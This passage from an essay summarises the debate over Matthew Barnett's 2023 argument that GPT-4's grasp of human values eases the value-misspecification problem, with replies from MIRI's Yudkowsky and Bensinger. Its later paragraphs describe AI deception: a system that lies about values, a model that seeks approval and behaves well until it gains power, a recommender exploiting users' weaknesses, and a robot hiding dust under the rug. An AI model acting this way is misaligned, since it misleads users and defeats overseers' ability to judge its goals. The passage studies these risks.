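In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that systems like GPT-4 had already made part of the alignment problem easier than some people had expected. He focused on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had often warned that human values are too complex to specify. In an essay by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone whose mother needs rescuing from a building wishes for her to be farther from its centre. The wish leaves out nearly everything they care about, such as her getting out unhurt.

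Barnett observed that GPT-4 generally does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, though he did not claim that it cares about human values. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's, whereas an AI that merely understood values might lie about them or keep silent. Barnett thought this would soon give designers an adequate "human value function", which they could try to make an AI pursue.

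Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He considers shaping an AI's preferences hard, and he thinks the complexity of values matters because it makes that task harder and more dangerous. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, did not think the institute had ever considered a tool like Barnett's an important part of the problem, or expected it to solve much.

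One participant tried to pin down the disagreement by imagining the code. Human values would take a very long description, so an AI is unlikely to acquire them by chance, but with GPT-4 available, the programmer can replace that description with a line that asks GPT-4 what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary. One reply was that a line telling the AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve much. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the context, while a language model can be part of the AI and have access to all the AI's information about the situation.

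This advantage makes it easier for the AI to get a human-like opinion, but it doesn't show that the opinion is correct. The stranger on the phone and GPT-4 are both in Carol's position. Using either as a guide to someone's values still requires the two stipulations, that the statements express judgements and that the judgements track what the person wants. Barnett answered that matching human judgement is a fair standard, since Yudkowsky's own essay had described the target as the judgements a person would make. The 2018 critic would probably have rejected that standard, because a person may judge X now but Y after reflection.

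Barnett's examples also concern outcomes that almost everyone judges alike. A model may correctly label injuring somebody's mother as bad and still fail to predict whether Alice wants Bob's money. Value learning requires knowledge of both shared judgments and what particular people want, and GPT-4's good answers to general moral questions are evidence mainly of the first.

Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. This is hard to know because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to any agent, so people trying to work out an AI's goals face the same problem as an AI trying to work out theirs. The model's answers alone are consistent with both a system whose goal is good outcomes and one whose goal is to give answers people approve of. The two could behave identically in every conversation so far and differ when the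 AI has more power.

An AI can use knowledge of what people want for purposes other than helping them. GPT-5 used its predictions to beat its opponents at rock-paper-scissors, and Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender did more harm as it learned its users' weaknesses. One commenter who sided with Yudkowsky accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but thought the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care robustly. A powerful AI might learn to pursue approval for its own sake, or its good behaviour might break down once it searched hard for the best-rated action. A language model shown only the clean floor would give a good rating to the cleaning robot that swept dust under the rug.
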